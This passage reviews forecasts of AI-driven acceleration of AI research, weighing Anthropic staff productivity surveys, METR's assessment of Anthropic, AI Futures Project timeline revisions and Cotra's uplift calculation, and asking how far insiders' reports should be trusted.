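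The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo preferred five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. He estimated the current uplift at 2, half of what the staff reported, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Measured above the baseline of 1, that is growth from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months and end in spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give late 2027.

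The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overstate their gains, but argues that this distorts the size of the gains more than their growth. If staff always report twice the true extra speed, the true speeds are 1.125 and 2.5 times normal, and the extra speed has still grown 12-fold, from 0.125 to 1.5.

This only works if the bias stays the same, and it could easily have grown with excitement about agents. If the 1.25 was accurate but the 4 should have been 2, the doubling time was 3.5 months even before the correction for Mythos. The surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median for people chosen from the heaviest Claude Code users and the second is a geometric mean.

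Others were more skeptical of Anthropic's surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. wunan started a LessWrong discussion of an earlier Anthropic survey, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. One commenter didn't believe these figures, citing METR's first trial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define its terms precisely and suggested that a third party question the staff instead.

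### The November revisions

The AI Futures forecasters revised their timelines again after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which was the biggest single reason for the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

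They read the report as implying that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's unredacted evidence may be that strong, but the public can't check. Alternatively, the model may have been wrong to begin with, and Lifland and colleagues examine several possible errors in it.

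The public figures are quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold speedup in AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

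A calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, seemed to confirm the staff surveys. Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Since computing power also contributes to progress, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, so on a simple model the labor uplift must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to around 10, close to the 12 or so that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

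This seems to support the self-reports independently only if overall progress is in fact twice as fast. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, the same reasoning implies that algorithms are improving about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and that the labor uplift is about 3 before the adjustment for harder ideas. A reported uplift of 12 would then be a large exaggeration.

### Should forecasters have listened sooner?

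Mowshowitz thinks people who were surprised by METR's report had made a mistake earlier. Employees of AI companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was fast, and if they were telling the truth, people should have expected the report's findings. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had already put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report.

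A good general argument for this view is that experts see work that benchmarks don't cover, such as whole projects, awkward old code and problems that take weeks to show up. Company staff also use models long before the public does. Some of the most useful reports in spring 2026 came from people like Stenberg, who could compare his incoming bug reports with years of earlier ones.

But insiders being right once doesn't tell us how much to trust them, because nobody seems to have counted how often they said the same thing when progress was ordinary. They also own shares in the companies, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work there. The comparison with METR isn't quite fair, because METR's researchers saw internal data before changing their minds, whereas outsiders had only the insiders' word.

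Benchmarks can also miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November made models look worse. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to experts' reports of particular results in their own field, and much less to their general impressions of how fast AI is progressing.

### The December reports a year later

The claim that agents had become useful for most everyday coding has held up well. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the enthusiasm had been only a holiday fad, output should have fallen back in the spring. More verbose code can't easily explain the increase, since AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025 and newer models aren't much more verbose. But Anthropic's staff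 are unusually keen users, and they had Mythos Preview from late February.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that the models suddenly jumped in November or December, because METR's horizons for those months were close to the trend. Suppose the forecaster in the first example thinks this result would be 30% likely if there was a jump and 70% likely if there wasn't. Their probability of a jump falls from 33% to 18%, slightly below where it started.

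Some readers took the reports to mean that AI progress was speeding up, and they may have been right, but for reasons users couldn't see. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to around October 2025. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but think other factors mattered more in late 2025. So even if progress was already speeding up that winter, this doesn't show that coding agents were responsible.

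The strongest evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that released models alone could show only one jump, at Mythos, with no change in the pace of progress before or after it.

Many programmers were surprised by how good agents had become, but progress was still slower than some forecasters had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. In February, when excitement about agents was at its height, they found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

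Anyone who concluded that agents could now do an engineer's whole job was furthest from the truth. Naam's benchmark-based extrapolation gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizons for the companies' own work were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Critics have objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are. But even if the true gap were ten times smaller, agents would still be reliable only on jobs of an hour or two.
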